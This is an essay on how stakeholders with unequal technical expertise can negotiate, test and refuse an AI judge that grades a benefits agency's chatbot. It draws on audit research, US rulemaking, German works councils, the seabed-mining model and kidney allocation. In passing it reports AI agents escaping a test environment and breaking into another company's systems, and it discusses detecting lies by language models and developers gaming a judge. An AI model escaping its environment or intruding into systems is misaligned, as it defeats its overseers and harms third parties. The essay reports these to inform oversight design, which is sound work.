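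Testers also need to know that the answers come from the real judge. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) show in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that black-box results reliably reflect how an AI system would behave in practice only if the developer is honest. Cen and Alur had earlier written that this was guaranteed. The 2026 study simulated developers who answered an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Auditing software that saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than chance at detecting the switch, however many queries it made. It did better when it could also see inside the model.

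The simulation used small, simple classifiers and a deception the researchers designed to be hard to spot, so it is not evidence that vendors cheat this way. The benefits group could guard against such cheating with little effort by having a neutral person submit test replies through the agency's live system, instead of relying on the vendor's engineer to pass on the results.

### Opening up the model

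An expert with full access to a model can examine its internal activity, retrain it to bring out hidden abilities, and search for weaknesses much more efficiently. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to users' politics. If software couldn't tell from the model's internal activity whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against pandering than a batch of harmless replies. An expert might also investigate whether a judge treats replies differently when the claimant's question contains spelling mistakes. Someone without technical skill would learn nothing from looking at the model, which is an enormous collection of numbers, and would have to rely on the expert's interpretation.

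Experts don't always need this much access either. One of Goyal and colleagues' experiments, like the Spanish problem, involved estimating how differently a classifier treated two groups of people. When the auditing software was large enough, extra queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Internal access helped much more in detecting lies told by language models, but detectors with full access scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and only 0.67 on new kinds, where 0.5 is chance.

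Full access is also hard to get. A vendor that rents its judge model from another company can't give anyone full access to it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outsiders' access to the leading AI systems is at the developer's discretion and is often limited to queries.

The benefits group would do better to ask for the vendor's own test records. Casper and colleagues call such material "outside-the-box" access, which also includes source code, training data and documentation. Records of earlier tests help outsiders look for problems that the developer hasn't already checked for. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels of access, each with more information and deeper access to the model. The benefits group could separate the two and ask for a lot of information but only black-box access to the model. A claimant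 can read a list of replies that the judge got wrong, but not the model itself.

### Reasons for secrecy

Vendors and test-makers have three main reasons to keep parts of a judge secret. People might game it, test cases might leak, and competitors might copy it.

Hiding how the judge scores from claimants does not prevent gaming, because claimants don't write the chatbot's replies. The danger comes from developers, who can build a chatbot that scores well without helping anyone if they know exactly how the judge scores. A vendor that supplies both the chatbot and the judge already knows this.

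The risk of leaks is a better reason for secrecy. Once test cases are public, developers may train on them, deliberately or not, and a high score is then weak evidence of performance on new cases. In the benefits group, though, the vendor is the party that shouldn't see the cases. The claimants' representatives and a neutral third party could keep a reserve of replies that the vendor has never seen.

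A Google pilot suggests a way to test the judge on secret replies without requiring the vendor to hand the judge over, which a vendor might object to. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test of a Gemini Flash Lite model in a secure computing environment, where Google couldn't see the outside evaluators' prompts and the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights. A similar arrangement could protect both the vendor's instructions and the representatives' replies, though it wouldn't help the representatives decide which replies to include.

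The vendor has no trade-secret reason to hide criteria that the group wrote or a pass mark that the agency chose. It has a stronger case for protecting its own instructions or a model it has specially trained. Even allowing queries carries some risk, because outsiders can use them to copy a model's abilities or extract its training data, as Goyal and colleagues note. Limiting the number of queries would reduce that risk.

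Giving chosen representatives confidential access can protect most of what is left. Casper and colleagues describe remote tools that run an auditor's tests without releasing the model, secure rooms at the developer's offices, and confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors. International inspectors already visit nuclear facilities, where leaked information could do far more damage. The *Short Guide* adds that if confidential information could expose participants to legal liability, the convener should say so in the invitation. This warning matters especially to a claimants' representative who can't afford a lawyer.

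However, a representative who signs a confidentiality agreement may be unable to tell other claimants why they oppose the judge. Those claimants then can't properly review the draft, and proper review is one of the seven conditions of a legitimate process. The agreement should therefore let representatives report error rates, describe what they tested and show example replies, even if they can't reveal the vendor's instructions.

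The party under examination shouldn't set the terms of access alone. Goyal and colleagues describe what happened after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices conducting the only outside investigation. They could look into only seven questions agreed in advance, couldn't query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report. Such an investigation may be better than none, but readers can judge its findings only if they know about the restrictions. Casper and colleagues likewise want auditors to disclose their access and methods.

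For the benefits group, a reasonable division would look like this.

| | The public | All twenty representatives |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria, weights and pass mark | Yes | Yes |
| Results by language and other groups, with anonymised examples | Yes | Yes |
| Model version and full instructions | If the vendor agrees | Yes, in confidence if necessary |
| Freedom to submit cases | Not necessarily | Yes, up to a generous limit |
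| Reserve test replies | No | Only those with no part in building the judge or chatbot |

### An open standard with a private judge

AILuminate, a safety test for chatbots, already combines criteria from many parties with a judge that most of them can't inspect. MLCommons, which develops shared tests for AI, brought together policymakers, technology companies and others to define what the test should measure. MLCommons' *Technical Users* sets out four versions of the test.

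| Version | Prompts | Judge | Can a developer publish the result under MLCommons' name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200, open to all | Open source | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000 | Open source | No |
| Online practice | 12,000 | Private | No |
| Official | 12,000, confidential | Private | Yes |

Anyone can read the standard, download the demo prompts, run the testing software with an open-source judge and see the published grades. MLCommons keeps the official prompts private so that developers can't train on them. In October 2025 it still described the official judge, which combines the verdicts of several models, as private too. For version 1.0, it kept the choice of models and the rule for combining them confidential so that nobody could use the judge as a filter to earn a perfect score. MLCommons has a stronger reason for secrecy than the benefits agency would have, because the developers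 who take the test could exploit its judge.

The open standard is still worth having. Under version 1.0, legal or financial advice is acceptable if the reply includes a suitable disclaimer, and human raters must not consider whether the advice is accurate. A claimant needs no technical skill to see from this that a good AILuminate grade does not mean a chatbot will give the right renewal deadline.

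The same claimant can't find out how the private judge decides what counts as a disclaimer. MLCommons expects the offline practice test to give broadly the same statistical results as the official one in most cases, but broad agreement could still hide a gap like the 80 replies that never said how to apply. MLCommons also designed the version 1.0 judge to pass as few unsafe replies as possible, which made it more likely to fail replies that were safe. That may well be the right balance for a safety test, but people outside MLCommons had little chance to argue about it because the development of version 1.0 included no public comment period.

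### Should a draft show who changed it?

The *Short Guide* recommends openness about proposals but not about who made them. It advises participants not to claim authorship of ideas, and drafters not to show where a change came from. People tend to answer a rival's proposal with a counter-proposal, and they find it harder to accept an improvement when they know who suggested it. Anonymity can also help claimants, whose wording might get a fairer hearing if nobody knows it came from someone without technical training.

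This advice assumes that people can judge a change by reading it. Suppose the engineer suggests replacing "must not discourage an eligible person from applying" with "must not advise an eligible person against applying". The engineer has tested both versions and knows that under the new one, the judge passes 80 more replies that leave out how to apply. To the others, the change looks like a helpful clarification. If they knew who had suggested it, they might ask whether the engineer had tested it.

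However, the proposer's name is only a rough clue to whether a change is harmful. The engineer will also suggest many harmless changes, and an agency manager might propose a harmful one on the engineer's advice. The others need to know what the proposer has found out, so a better ground rule would require anyone who has tested a change to share the results. The neutral could then run the old and new wording on the same replies and show everyone which verdicts changed, without naming the author. MultEval's history takes a middle course between naming and anonymity by marking changes with the contributor's role.

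Someone who controls the judge can change the model, the instructions or the pass mark without asking the group, so a log should record who made each change, when and why.

The Guide recommends written summaries of every discussion, partly because they can clarify the group's intent in a later dispute over interpretation. A record of changed verdicts would do this better than a summary. If someone asks a year later whether the group meant to pass replies that leave out how to apply, the record will show whether the members saw those 80 verdicts change before they signed.

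## Can people refuse a judge they cannot test?

Showing people how a change affects the verdicts is of little use if they can't do anything about it. In consensus building, their last resort is to withhold agreement. A refusal is effective only if the group's decision rule counts it, the person refusing knows what they are turning down, and they can tolerate what happens without an agreement. Unequal inspection mainly limits what people with less access know about the judge they would be refusing. It also makes the decision rule harder for them to use, even though its wording stays the same. What happens without an agreement depends mainly on the convener, though people who can't test the proposed judge also can't tell whether the agency's fallback would be any better.

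### Who can block a proposal?

In the benefits group, the 90% floor lets eighteen members outvote both claimants' representatives. It also gives any three members a veto, because seventeen votes make only 85%. The agency and the vendor hold five seats between them, so together they can block any proposal, while the claimants need an ally. Innes's requirement that every major interest agree would remove that difference.

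The rule must also define how abstentions count. In 2026 a committee negotiated new US rules on accreditation, the approval that colleges need before their students can get federal aid. According to CECU's *Accreditation, Innovation, and Modernization (AIM) Negotiated Rulemaking Session Two Recap*, all the negotiators voted for the final package except those representing students and veterans, who abstained. The vote still counted as consensus, and the Department of Education had to use the agreed text in its proposed rule.

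Innes observes that people often stand aside when a proposal doesn't serve their interests but doesn't necessarily harm them. This makes sense if they know the proposal is harmless. But a claimants' representative might abstain from a vote on an AI judge because they can't tell whether it is harmful, and a rule that counts only opposition would treat their uncertainty as permission. The benefits group could let members record that they are "unable to assess" a proposal, and postpone the decision until those members have what they need to assess it.

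A drawback of giving every interest a veto is that strong parties can use it too. New America's *We Just Disagree* recounts an example from an earlier round of talks about federal student aid. The Department of Education exempted doctoral programmes from a requirement to take attendance in online courses, partly to meet the concerns of a negotiator for for-profit colleges, but the negotiator voted against the proposal anyway and prevented consensus. In the benefits group, the vendor could similarly block any criterion that its judge applies badly.

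### Asking holdouts what would satisfy them

Outnumbered members still have some protection, because Susskind's method has the group ask holdouts what change would satisfy them. A neighbour who objects to a six-storey building can ask for four storeys and know what they would be getting. But holdouts who can't test an AI judge can only ask to reword its criteria, without knowing how that would change its verdicts.

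Suppose the claimants' representatives object that the judge passes replies that never say how to apply. When asked for a change, they propose adding "encourages eligible people to apply", and the agency and the vendor accept at once. The judge then rewards replies that sound warm but give no link or phone number. The group has followed the procedure and recorded the objection as resolved, and the representatives have used up their best chance to press it.

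People who cannot test the wording of a judge's criteria would do better to ask for a result and leave the wording to someone who can. They could offer to sign if the judge fails at least 76 of the 80 replies that leave out a way to apply. The agency could agree on the condition that the judge also fails no more than 20 of the 880 sound replies. *A Short Guide to Consensus Building* recommends this "if...then" form for bridging differences, and it suits AI judges well because people need no technical skill to check whether a reply contains a phone number. The final check should use the reserve of replies that the vendor hasn't seen.

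This helps only with faults the holdouts already know about. If nobody has shown them the 80 replies, they may distrust the judge in general but have no change to propose. The others could easily mistake that for stubbornness.

### Weighing objections instead of counting them

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, protects minorities differently. It has no formal members, so it's hard to define who could vote. Its working groups look for "rough consensus", which Resnick (2014) explains in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* as a matter of answering objections. The chair may declare rough consensus over a continuing objection only if the group has properly considered the objection and has a good reason not to accommodate it.

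In one of Resnick's examples, a hundred people support a new protocol and a few object that it will congest the network. If nobody answers the objection, the group doesn't have even rough consensus, however many people say the protocol is ready. An objection also stays open if the person who raised it gives up without being persuaded, which Resnick calls capitulation. Both points would help the claimants' representatives, who could hold up a proposal with eighteen supporters and whose objection would stand even if they got tired of a technical argument.

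Another of Resnick's examples is less encouraging for claimants who can't run the judge. Half a dozen experts settle on a well-understood algorithm, but one of them prefers a more elegant alternative and recruits a hundred people to support it. The chair asks whether the newcomers have any further information. They have none, so the chair can declare rough consensus against their wishes. Resnick wants to stop people from winning by packing the group, but the claimants might also have no further information to give, even if they were right.

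The IETF's method depends on objectors who can give technical reasons and a chair who can evaluate them. Its motto pairs rough consensus with "running code", meaning that working products count for more than theoretical designs. In the benefits group, only the five members from the agency and the vendor have anything to run. A chair who knew enough to weigh technical objections might well come from the agency or the vendor too, and claimants would struggle to appeal against a technical mistake they couldn't detect.

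The group could keep the IETF's principle but change who has to supply the evidence. A member could open an objection with an example and a reason in ordinary language, such as "A student who gets this reply will think they aren't allowed to apply." Someone with access to the judge would then have to show how it treats similar replies before the objection could be closed. The chair could still overrule the objection if a fix would delay too many sound replies, but would have to explain that choice to whoever raised it.

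The Guide encourages parties to bundle issues and give way on those that matter less to them. Resnick rejects "horse-trading", in which two people drop their objections to each other's proposals, because it leaves the product with two unresolved faults instead of one. The Guide's advice seems right for preferences. Claimants might accept a sterner tone about reporting income in return for a promise that held-back replies will reach them within a day. But if they trade away an objection that the judge overlooks omitted deadlines, families will still miss those deadlines. People who can't test the judge may not know whether the objection they are giving up concerns a preference or a fault.

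Resnick concedes that many of the IETF's practices don't follow these principles, so the document is better evidence of what experienced participants aim for than of what usually happens.

### What a blind signature is worth

A simple calculation shows how much the lack of a test can cost. Suppose the claimants' representatives value a good judge at +10, because people would get sound answers sooner, and a bad one at −20, because families would act on wrong deadlines or give up. Having no judge is worth 0, since staff would go on reading every reply. If *p* is the chance that the judge is bad, signing without a test is worth

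$$10(1-p)-20p=10-30p$$

This is positive only if *p* is below one third. If the representatives could first test the judge, and the test was always right, they would sign only for a good judge. That option would be worth $10(1-p)$.

| Chance that the judge is bad | Sign without testing | Refuse | Test, then sign only if it is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 0 | 9 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| One third | 0 | 0 | 6.7 |
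| 40% | −2 | 0 | 6 |

If the chance that the judge is bad is 25%, the representatives should sign even if they can't test it, but a test would triple the value of the decision. At 40% they should refuse, although the judge is still more likely to be good than bad. If ten agencies offered them judges with those odds, refusing them all would on average reject four bad judges and six good ones. Both the agencies and the claimants would be worse off than if the representatives could test the judges.

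Real tests make mistakes but can still be valuable. If there is a 25% chance that the judge is bad, a test that caught 80% of bad judges and wrongly rejected 10% of good ones would make the decision worth 5.75, more than twice the value of signing without a test.

The figures are invented, and the hardest one to estimate in practice is *p*. People who can't inspect the judge must get their estimate elsewhere, and the most confident source will usually be the vendor. If the vendor convinces the representatives that the risk is 10% when it is really 40%, they will expect to gain 7 points from signing when they should expect to lose 2. They will also see little reason to ask for a test, because at 10% it seems to add only 2 points.

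The +10 may also be too high, since some claimants may not want even a good judge. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study of benefit recipients' views on AI in welfare decisions. The prospect of a right to appeal raised their trust only slightly and didn't change their basic opposition to the AI. They might object less to an AI judge that only checks a chatbot's replies. But if the representatives found that their members valued a good judge at +4, they should sign without testing it only when the risk was below one in six.

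### When refusing is worse than signing

Refusal is worth zero if the agency then leaves the present system in place. Suppose the agency would instead write its own criteria and install a judge worth −8 to claimants. Signing blind at a 40% risk is worth −2, which is now better than refusing, so the representatives would sign even though they expected the judge to do harm. Nobody could tell from their signatures that they had signed unwillingly.

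Negotiators faced a similar choice in November 2025, when a committee was deciding which US degrees should count as "professional" under new student loan rules. One negotiator had proposed a definition covering more health professions, which everyone except the Department of Education seemed to support. In a transcript published by the US Department of Education (2025), an official told the negotiators that without consensus the Department would reconsider every concession it had made, and might go back to the ten programmes it had started with. The official added that this was "not to bully you into voting". According to ASAHP's *Department of Education Negotiated Rulemaking for Higher Education Reaches Consensus* (2025), an account by an association of health professions schools, the committee accepted the narrower definition to secure its other gains.

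The Department was the only holdout on that proposal. Everyone had a veto, but the Department's was much stronger because it could write the rule itself if the talks failed. The negotiators may still have been right to sign, since they kept concessions they would otherwise have risked. But their agreement is weak evidence that they thought the definition was good.

Refusing can also achieve very little. In 2025 another committee discussed which employers should qualify for Public Service Loan Forgiveness, a programme that cancels the remaining student debt of long-serving public servants. The US Department of Education reported that it had made 15 substantive changes in response to the committee's suggestions and that only one negotiator opposed the result. That vote prevented consensus, but the Department still proposed a rule on 18 August and published the final version on 31 October, according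 to its *Negotiated Rulemaking for Higher Education 2025-2026*.

### Is refusal empty, or is it a lever?

On one view, claimants who can't test the judge can only guess whether to accept or refuse it. They can't use a right of veto well, even if the agency points out that they have one. On this view, the group should arrange inspection first and consider vetoes later.

On the other view, weaker parties get a judge inspected by refusing to accept it untested. If the agency needs the claimants' agreement, the claimants can refuse to sign until someone they trust has tested the judge, even if they know nothing about it themselves. Innes supports this view by arguing that stronger players co-opt weaker ones when the weaker ones don't realise how much they are needed. By implication, claimants who wait until they understand the judge before using their leverage may give up their best means of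 understanding it.

German workplaces come close to combining the two. Employees there can elect a works council, an in-house body that represents them. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers, explains that an employer needs the council's agreement before it uses AI that can monitor staff or adopts AI-based principles for assessing them. Brenscheidt's *Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026) calls this a veto and contrasts it with a right to be consulted. An employer would probably need the council's agreement to have an AI judge grade its employees' work.

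The council also has help in deciding whether to use its veto. German law treats an outside expert as necessary whenever a works council has to assess the introduction or use of AI, according to the law firm Freshfields, and Covington adds that the employer must pay. The council must still agree the details with the employer, under the wording of the law quoted by Möllenkamp, a labour court judge.

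Employers appear to take the veto seriously. The CHRO Association's *A Toolkit for Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026) advises them to involve works councils early and prepare the technical briefing before negotiations begin. This fits the idea that people explain a system more readily when they need permission to use it. But the statute provides the expert, so the German case doesn't show that a veto alone would have secured one. Advice to employers also isn't evidence of how well councils understand the systems they approve.

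The threat to refuse also has to be believable. In the calculation above, claimants who put the risk at 25% would rather sign without a test, for 2.5, than lose the judge and get 0. An agency that knew this could deny them a test and expect them to sign anyway. The claimants could make their threat more credible by getting a mandate beforehand. If a claimants' union has publicly instructed its representatives not to sign for an untested judge, the agency can't count on them to give way in the meeting. Claimants who put the risk at 40% don't need a mandate, because refusing is their better choice.

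A vendor's response to a request for testing can be evidence of how good its judge is. Suppose that 150 of 200 vendors have good judges and 50 have bad ones. If 20% of the vendors with good judges refuse tests, perhaps to protect trade secrets, and 70% of those with bad judges refuse, then 30 vendors with good judges and 35 with bad ones will refuse. Claimants who initially put the chance of a bad judge at 25% should raise it to 54% after a refusal, well above the point at which they should stop agreeing to an untested judge. The inference is weaker if the vendor doesn't know that its judge is bad. A vendor that reads "discourage" narrowly may think its judge is excellent and refuse tests only for commercial reasons.

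Claimants' refusal to sign without a test seems better described as leverage when the agency can't go ahead without them. If it can, claimants who refuse may get neither the test nor any influence over the criteria.

### What the convener may do alone

In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) offer the Democracy Levels, a scale for how much power an organisation hands over to a democratic process. They modelled the levels partly on those used for automation in self-driving cars. Applied to the benefits agency, the levels would look like this.

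| Level | Who controls the judge's criteria? |
|---|---|
| 0 | The agency writes them alone |
| 1 | The group makes recommendations, which the agency interprets as it likes |
| 2 | The group writes finished criteria, which take effect unless the agency amends or vetoes them by a procedure set in advance |
| 3 | The group's criteria bind the agency, provided that they are feasible and within the group's remit |
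| 4 | The agency also commits to starting a binding process automatically in certain circumstances, such as a change of vendor |
| 5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how such processes take place |

Many projects that consult the public are near the bottom of this scale. Ovadya and colleagues describe the Collective Constitutional AI experiment as arguably a move from level 0 to level 1. They think it could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had set rules in advance for editing and accepting the public's principles, and level 3 if Anthropic had committed to adopting them. One organisation can be at different levels for different decisions. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about individual posts, which Ovadya and colleagues put at level 4, but its advice on wider policy is at level 1.

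*The urban right to AI* (2026) describes a similar pattern in participatory AI, where expert institutions define the problem, choose the metrics and control updates, while the public can give feedback but has no right to decide. Most of what stakeholders can negotiate about an AI judge is who controls its metrics and updates.

A high level on the scale wouldn't by itself protect the two claimants' representatives. The scale measures how much power moves from the agency to the group, not how the members share it. Even at level 3, the other eighteen members could bind the agency to criteria that claimants oppose.

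The levels also describe what happens to a decision once the group has reached it, but a successful refusal leaves the group without a decision. The Department of Education must propose whatever text a committee agrees on, which puts these negotiations somewhere near level 2. But if a committee fails to agree, the Department can write its own proposal. People who want to refuse need a promise that nothing will be done unless they agree, which is different from a promise to adopt whatever they agree on.

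Ovadya and colleagues warn that giving a process more power is risky if its participants are poorly informed, because the organisation could end up bound to a bad decision. This is a good reason not to make the benefits agency install whatever judge an uninformed group approves, but a weaker reason to deny the group a veto. If claimants wrongly block a good judge, staff keep reading the replies and the group can reconsider next month, whereas if they wrongly approve a bad one, families may lose benefits before anyone notices. The delay from a veto also does harm, and a veto that lasted for years would be hard to defend on these grounds.

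Consensus building in Susskind's tradition doesn't require binding power. The *Short Guide* tells groups to accept an advisory role if that is all they can get, since officials will still want to know which options have everyone's support. Susskind is clear that the elected body keeps its formal authority, and asks why officials would turn down a proposal that all their constituents had helped to write. That argument explains why officials might adopt an agreement, but it gives much less reason to think they would respect a refusal.

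Weaker parties can still do well in such negotiations. Susskind cites case studies of environmental justice disputes in which community groups won few or no lawsuits, while mediation brought substantial gains for the least powerful parties. But mediation happens only when the stronger side is willing to negotiate, so in many of these disputes that side may already have needed something from the community.

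An advisory group's influence depends on whether officials are reluctant to go ahead without its support. Amsterdam consulted a participation council of up to 15 citizens and representatives of interest groups while it developed Smart Check, an algorithm to help staff decide which applications for social assistance needed further investigation. According to a project overview on openresearch.amsterdam, the council could give advice whether or not the city asked for it. The city ran its pilot from April to August 2023 and had discontinued the council by 2024. A benefits group in the same position should at least publish its members' objections alongside the criteria, so that the agency can't present eighteen signatures as the agreement of everyone affected.

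The benefits agency could offer more than this without giving claimants a permanent veto. It could promise that staff will keep reading every reply until each major interest has agreed to the judge or a neutral panel has ruled on the objection. Similarly, under German law a conciliation committee can replace a works council's consent, though Covington expects reforms intended to make it faster and easier for employers to introduce AI. The panel would keep one interest from blocking a good judge indefinitely. But the agency should also promise that no judge will be approved until the claimants' side has had a chance to test it. Otherwise the agency and the vendor could withhold access, wait for the panel, and get the judge they wanted.

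## Can joint fact-finding make up for unequal expertise?

Even if claimants' representatives get a promise that the AI judge will be tested, they can't run the test themselves or easily tell whether someone else has run it well. Joint fact-finding is the part of consensus building meant for this problem. The parties agree on what they need to know and how to find it out, appoint people they all accept to do the work, and only then argue about what to do with the results.

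### Agreeing on how to find out

*A Short Guide to Consensus Building* warns that parties left to themselves will each produce facts that suit their own case, which it calls "adversary science". In the benefits group, the vendor might present a test showing 98% accuracy, while a claimants' lawyer presents terrible replies that the judge passed. Both could be genuine, and the group still wouldn't know how often the judge is wrong. Mostashari, in *Building the Role of Science in Environmental Policy Processes*, describes opponents in environmental disputes fighting over science when their real conflict is about values. Most stakeholders can't follow the analysis, so they drop out of the argument.

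To prevent this, the *Short Guide* has the parties agree in advance on three things: what information they want, who will produce it and how, and how they will handle gaps or disagreements between technical sources. The third is easy to forget. For example, the judge might pass a reply on one run and fail it on the next. If the group has already agreed to count such a reply as a failure, neither side can pick the run it prefers.

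In joint fact-finding, the participants choose the experts together, and a neutral party keeps in touch with them so that they understand what the group needs. A working group oversees the inquiry. The Guide says this working group shouldn't consist only of the most technically skilled members, because the inquiry is also a chance to learn. The working group can't make decisions. It takes its findings and some options back to the full group, which treats them as one input among several, since people can accept the same facts and still disagree about what to do.

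According to Mostashari, joint fact-finding may fail if the participants don't share their information, expertise and resources, or aren't committed to finding a solution. A vendor that withheld its earlier test results would break the first condition.

This is advice from practitioners, and it doesn't show that people with little expertise get better results. The two cases below are more informative because, in both, people who couldn't have built a formal model used one to negotiate, though neither negotiation followed the Guide's procedure exactly.

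### A model of mines that nobody had built

In the 1970s about 150 countries were negotiating a treaty on the law of the sea. Among other things, it would set what companies had to pay an international authority for metals mined from the deep seabed. Most delegates had no detailed, independent estimate of what such a mine would cost or earn. In 1978 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a computer model that estimated both, and delegates began asking the team to work out the effects of different payment schemes.

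Any delegation could read the team's report on the model's structure and assumptions, question the team, and have it test a proposal. Checking the program itself was much harder, and there was no time for a public review of each change the team made during the talks. Most delegates therefore had to trust the team, some of whose members belonged to the United States delegation.

The negotiators seem to have trusted MIT's model partly because of how it began. MIT hadn't designed it for the negotiation, and had even built American tax rules into it, so it looked less like an attempt to help one side. The team answered questions from every side, and the model's results were awkward for both camps, suggesting that industrial countries had exaggerated some of their economic fears and that some of the developing countries' rhetoric made little economic sense. James Sebenius, who examined four uses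 of models in negotiations in *The computer as mediator* (1981), notes that a model can let people feel "convinced" to move without "conceding" to an opponent.

The negotiators reached a compromise on payments in 1979. A mine would pay at lower rates until it had recovered its investment with interest, and at higher rates afterwards. They examined six scenarios with different metal prices and costs. After payments, a mine's annual return ranged from 6.1% to 23.9%, but the payments never lowered the return by more than 2.7 percentage points. Whether mining looked worthwhile therefore depended far more on the assumptions about prices and costs than on the payments. Tommy Koh, who chaired the talks on financial terms, said the group's experts could not have gone on without agreeing on a set of assumptions.

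Paul Engo of Cameroon, who chaired the committee on seabed matters, complained in 1978 that the models rested on fictitious data and had turned delegates into "mere spectators" of a contest between experts. Nyhart and Dauer (1986) identify a related weakness in *A Preliminary Analysis of the Uses of Scientific Models in Dispute Prevention*. They say an "ordained" model, meaning one that the parties accept but didn't build, may have little influence on people who neither helped to develop it nor understand its limits.

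It is unclear how well the agreement on payments held outside the negotiations. When the United States later reviewed the treaty and listed the changes it wanted, the financial terms weren't among them. But Van Nijen, Van Passel and Squires (2018) include the payment regime among the reasons many developed countries found the treaty's mining provisions unacceptable. The model's forecasts haven't had a real test either. According to Greenpeace (2026), the International Seabed Authority had not approved a contract for commercial mining as of February 2026.

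Nyhart and Samarasan (1987), in *The Elements of Negotiation Management*, say that the model helped the negotiators reach consensus. Nyhart had led the MIT team, so he was partly judging his own work, but the negotiators did keep using the model and reach agreement.

### Who gets the next kidney?

More than 100,000 people in the United States are waiting for a kidney, and a national algorithm determines who is offered each kidney from a deceased donor. Robinson's *Voices in the Code* describes how patients, surgeons, data scientists, officials and advocates redesigned that algorithm between 2004 and 2014.

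Anyone could read the old and proposed rules, but they consisted of "formulas on top of formulas", as Robinson put it in a talk at Data & Society, and reading them gave people little sense of where the kidneys would go. A separate non-profit organisation, the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, simulated the proposals and published the results, so a patients' group could take part without employing its own statisticians. Patients also had some formal power. Under the current bylaws, transplant candidates, recipients, donors and their relatives must hold at least a quarter of the seats on the board that approves the rules.

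One early proposal would have given kidneys to the people who stood to gain the most years of life. In the registry's simulation, the share going to people in their twenties tripled and the share going to people over 50 fell by about half. At a public meeting in Dallas in 2007, Clive Grawe, a traffic engineer with an inherited kidney disease, pointed out that the rule could penalize people who had looked after themselves and so needed a transplant later in life. The committees dropped the proposal. Grawe needed no statistical skill to make his argument, and the simulation showed how far the rule would shift kidneys away from older patients.

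The final rules reserved the best fifth of kidneys for the patients likely to live longest and allocated most of the rest mainly by waiting time. They also counted waiting time from the start of dialysis instead of from the day a patient joined the list. This helped people with poor access to healthcare, who tended to join late, and the gap between racial groups' chances of getting a transplant narrowed considerably.

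The redesign left out an important factor, geography. The country was divided into zones, and a donated organ went first to patients in the donor's zone. Robinson read thousands of pages of records and found hardly any discussion of the zones' borders, although the registry's own analysis showed that they influenced patients' chances more than any other factor that shouldn't matter. In 2017 Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who needed a lung, sued over the zones, and in less than a week the transplant network replaced them with circles around donor hospitals. The registry could have told the committees a great deal about geography, but nobody had the political will to reopen the question.

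Robinson also doubts that the participants reached consensus. He describes an "earned, mutual acquiescence", in which years of debate wore people down until they accepted a compromise they had helped to make. That is better than having no part in the compromise, but it comes close to what Resnick calls capitulation. Robinson's account relies on records and interviews, so it can't show how well most of the patients involved understood the simulations.

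An AI judge is harder to understand than the kidney rules but easier to test. Someone with enough patience can work out from the rules who should be offered a kidney, but nobody can reliably predict a judge's verdicts from its criteria. An expert can find out how a judge assesses a reply just by running it, whereas the registry can't simulate a change in the kidney rules without estimating how long people will live with and without a transplant.

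### A joint test of the benefits judge

The test below is a proposal for the benefits agency's group. Its steps come from joint fact-finding and the two cases above, and nobody has yet shown that they work for an AI judge.

The group starts by collecting cases. Suppose each of five stakeholder categories contributes 24 replies that it particularly wants the judge to get right. Claimants might include a reply that made someone give up, and caseworkers might include one that led to many phone calls. The neutral facilitator adds a random sample of past replies, large enough to estimate error rates for each affected group.

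A mixed panel then decides which replies should pass. It might have two claimants, two caseworkers, a charity worker and an agency manager. They mark the replies separately before seeing the judge's verdicts, since a confident score could sway someone who is unsure. Afterwards they compare and explain their marks, leaving any disagreements open instead of settling them by majority vote.

Before the judge runs, the full group sets the error rates it will accept. For example, it might require that the judge let through no more than 5% of faulty replies and hold back no more than 3% of sound ones, with the same limits for students, Spanish speakers and every other affected group. If the group saw the results first, and the judge had let through 12% of the faulty replies to students, somebody would probably argue that 12% was good enough for such a small group.

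An expert all the parties have accepted then runs the complete judge, with the instructions and pass mark the agency intends to use. The panel sorts every disagreement into one of three kinds.

| What happened | Diagnosis | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The panel agreed that a reply with the wrong deadline should fail, but the judge passed it | Judge error | The vendor changes the judge, and the expert tests it again on new replies |
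| Panel members differed over a reply that gave only a general helpline, then agreed once they had defined "a way to apply" | Unclear criterion | The drafters add the definition |
| Panel members understood one another but still differed over an accurate, stern warning about penalties | Conflict of values | The full group negotiates |

The parties may try to influence this sorting, because each diagnosis gives a different party work to do. The vendor would rather blame the wording than its judge. The agency might prefer to treat a conflict of values as unclear wording, because a definition is quicker to write than a compromise. To separate judge error from unclear wording, the neutral could show the criterion and the reply to ten people who had no part in the drafting. If nine read the criterion as the panel did, the wording is probably clear enough and the judge is at fault. If they split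 evenly, the drafters have more work to do on the wording.

Nyhart and Samarasan give some reasons for the group to do this work together, even though asking the expert to do it alone could save time. They argue that building a model together exposes unrealistic assumptions that negotiators had kept to themselves and directs attention to the issues instead of fixed positions. For example, a caseworker on the panel might find out that claimants rarely call the helpline because they expect to wait an hour. Nyhart and Dauer warn that the people who build a model may come to feel that it belongs to them, while those they represent feel left out. Both papers support these points with reasoning, not research findings. Even so, the claimants on the panel should show other claimants some of the disputed replies before the group negotiates over those replies.

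### When experts make value judgements

Nyhart and Dauer advise negotiators to ask scientists "is" questions rather than "ought" questions, but the two are easy to mix up. Suppose the expert tests the judge at two pass marks on 1,000 replies.

| Pass mark | Faulty replies let through | Sound replies held back |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 150 |

The expert might recommend 0.7 because it produces 80 mistakes instead of 160. That sounds technical, but it treats the two mistakes as equally bad. If letting a faulty reply through is *w* times as bad as holding a sound one back, the two pass marks do equal harm when

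$$30w+50=10w+150 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w=5$$

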